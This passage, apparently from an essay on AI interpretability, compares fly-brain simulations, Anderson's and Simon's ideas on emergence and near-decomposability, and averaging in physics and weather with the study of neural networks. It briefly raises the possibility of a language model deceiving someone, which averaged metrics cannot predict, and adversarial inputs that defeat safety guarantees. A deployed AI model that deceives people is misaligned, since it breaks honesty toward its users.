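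Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, instead set the missing values by training a simulated network. They fixed the wiring for 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-detecting pathways and trained the network solely to detect motion. The simulated neurons' responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, which were not used in training.

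These models make it hard to argue that we can learn little from a brain's wiring because everything depends on everything else. But they only provide predictions. To learn *why* a simulated neuron responds to upward motion, researchers have to analyse the simulation, just as interpretability researchers have to analyse a language model.

The visual model also had advantages that may not carry over to language models. A fly's eye consists of hundreds of nearly identical units, and the same types of neuron repeat behind each one with much the same connections, so one set of values works for all of them. Anatomists had already sorted the neurons into types. A transformer reuses its weights at every token, but nobody has found types of neuron within a layer that would let a few hundred numbers replace billions.

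### When can a theory skip the details?

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that someone who knew those laws could work out from them what large systems do. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, in which a nitrogen atom flips between two sides of a triangle of hydrogen atoms about 30 billion times a second. Because of this flipping, the molecule has no fixed lopsidedness, as the symmetry of the laws would suggest. A large molecule such as a sugar can't flip in practice and stays left- or right-handed, so chemists need concepts to describe it that the laws alone would hardly have suggested.

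Anderson's argument is about whether we could discover handedness by starting from atoms. It doesn't imply that we can't explain handedness through atoms once we have seen it. McKenzie's review *Emergence* (2025) treats novelty as the mark of an emergent property, meaning that the whole has the property and the parts don't. People have also associated emergence with irreducibility and unpredictability, but McKenzie says nobody has established that these are necessary or sufficient for it. He thinks progress often comes from identifying a scale between the atoms and the whole where new, weakly interacting entities appear. On this view, studying emergence mostly means looking for these intermediate entities.

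Some theories can leave out the small parts altogether. The pressure on a piston comes from molecules hitting it, but an engineer can calculate the pressure from the temperature and volume without following any of them, because their individual variations average out. If N molecules contribute independently and about equally, their total typically differs from its expected value by a fraction of about 1/√N. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so the fraction is less than one part in a hundred billion.

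Averaging isn't enough by itself, because the averages must also determine what happens next. Let x be the full state of a system, F the rule that gives its next state, and g(x) the few large-scale variables we care about. We can forget x if there is some rule G for which

g(F(x)) = G(g(x)).

Any two states with the same large-scale values must then have the same large-scale values at the next step. This nearly holds for air. Forecasters use the equations of fluid motion to calculate tomorrow's pressure, temperature, humidity and wind from today's, and represent the molecules with a few constants. It holds less well for clouds smaller than the squares of the forecasters' grid, which need approximate rules. Small errors also grow, so detailed forecasts become useless after about two weeks. Weather forecasting is therefore a less encouraging model for a top-down science of AI than it sounds.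 Meteorologists succeeded because they had variables that nearly meet this condition, and even they can't predict particular events far ahead.

Networks have at least one such variable. A language model's average prediction error falls so smoothly with its size and training that companies can forecast it before training begins, much as an engineer forecasts pressure. But that average can't be used to predict whether the model will deceive someone on a given occasion, and averaging is less help with the parts that decide a single answer. In the weight decomposition of the four-layer model, about 205 parts were needed per token. If these contributed independently and equally, 1/√N would be 7%, which is easily enough to change which of two close answers wins. Network parts are also neither equal nor interchangeable, since training shaped each of them separately.

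More specific candidates exist for particular behaviours. The J-space, the small set of word-related directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, came close to satisfying the equation when the model had to name an item it had thought of, but it clearly fails for fluent continuation. Current location, the most natural variable for the taxi models trained on shortest paths, also fails, because the models allowed different turns after two routes to the same corner. The answer therefore seems to depend on the behaviour and the training data. Researchers can check each case by looking for two inputs that agree on the proposed variables but lead to different behaviour.

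A system with no such averages may still divide into modules if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them, though the latter need not be negligible. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, called such systems *nearly decomposable* in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Each subsystem behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through their overall state. Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls and well-insulated walls between rooms, where each room contains cubicles separated by thin partitions. Temperatures within a room soon even out. After that, one temperature per room is enough to predict how the rooms slowly warm or cool each other. This would not work if the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions.

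Simon expected most complex systems to meet this condition because of how they arise. He imagined two watchmakers who are interrupted by phone calls while assembling watches of 1,000 parts. One builds stable units of ten parts and loses little work at each interruption, while the other has to start again each time and takes thousands of times as long to finish a watch. This argument applies poorly to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling finished units, loses no progress when interrupted, and doesn't directly reward keeping two mechanisms apart.

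A network could still be nearly decomposable. Simon's condition concerns how a system ordinarily behaves, and the four-layer model may well come close to meeting it. Random amounts of the parts labelled unneeded made little difference, as we would expect if those parts interact weakly with the needed ones. But an adversary could find combinations that mattered a great deal, and a safety guarantee would have to hold even when someone is searching for them.
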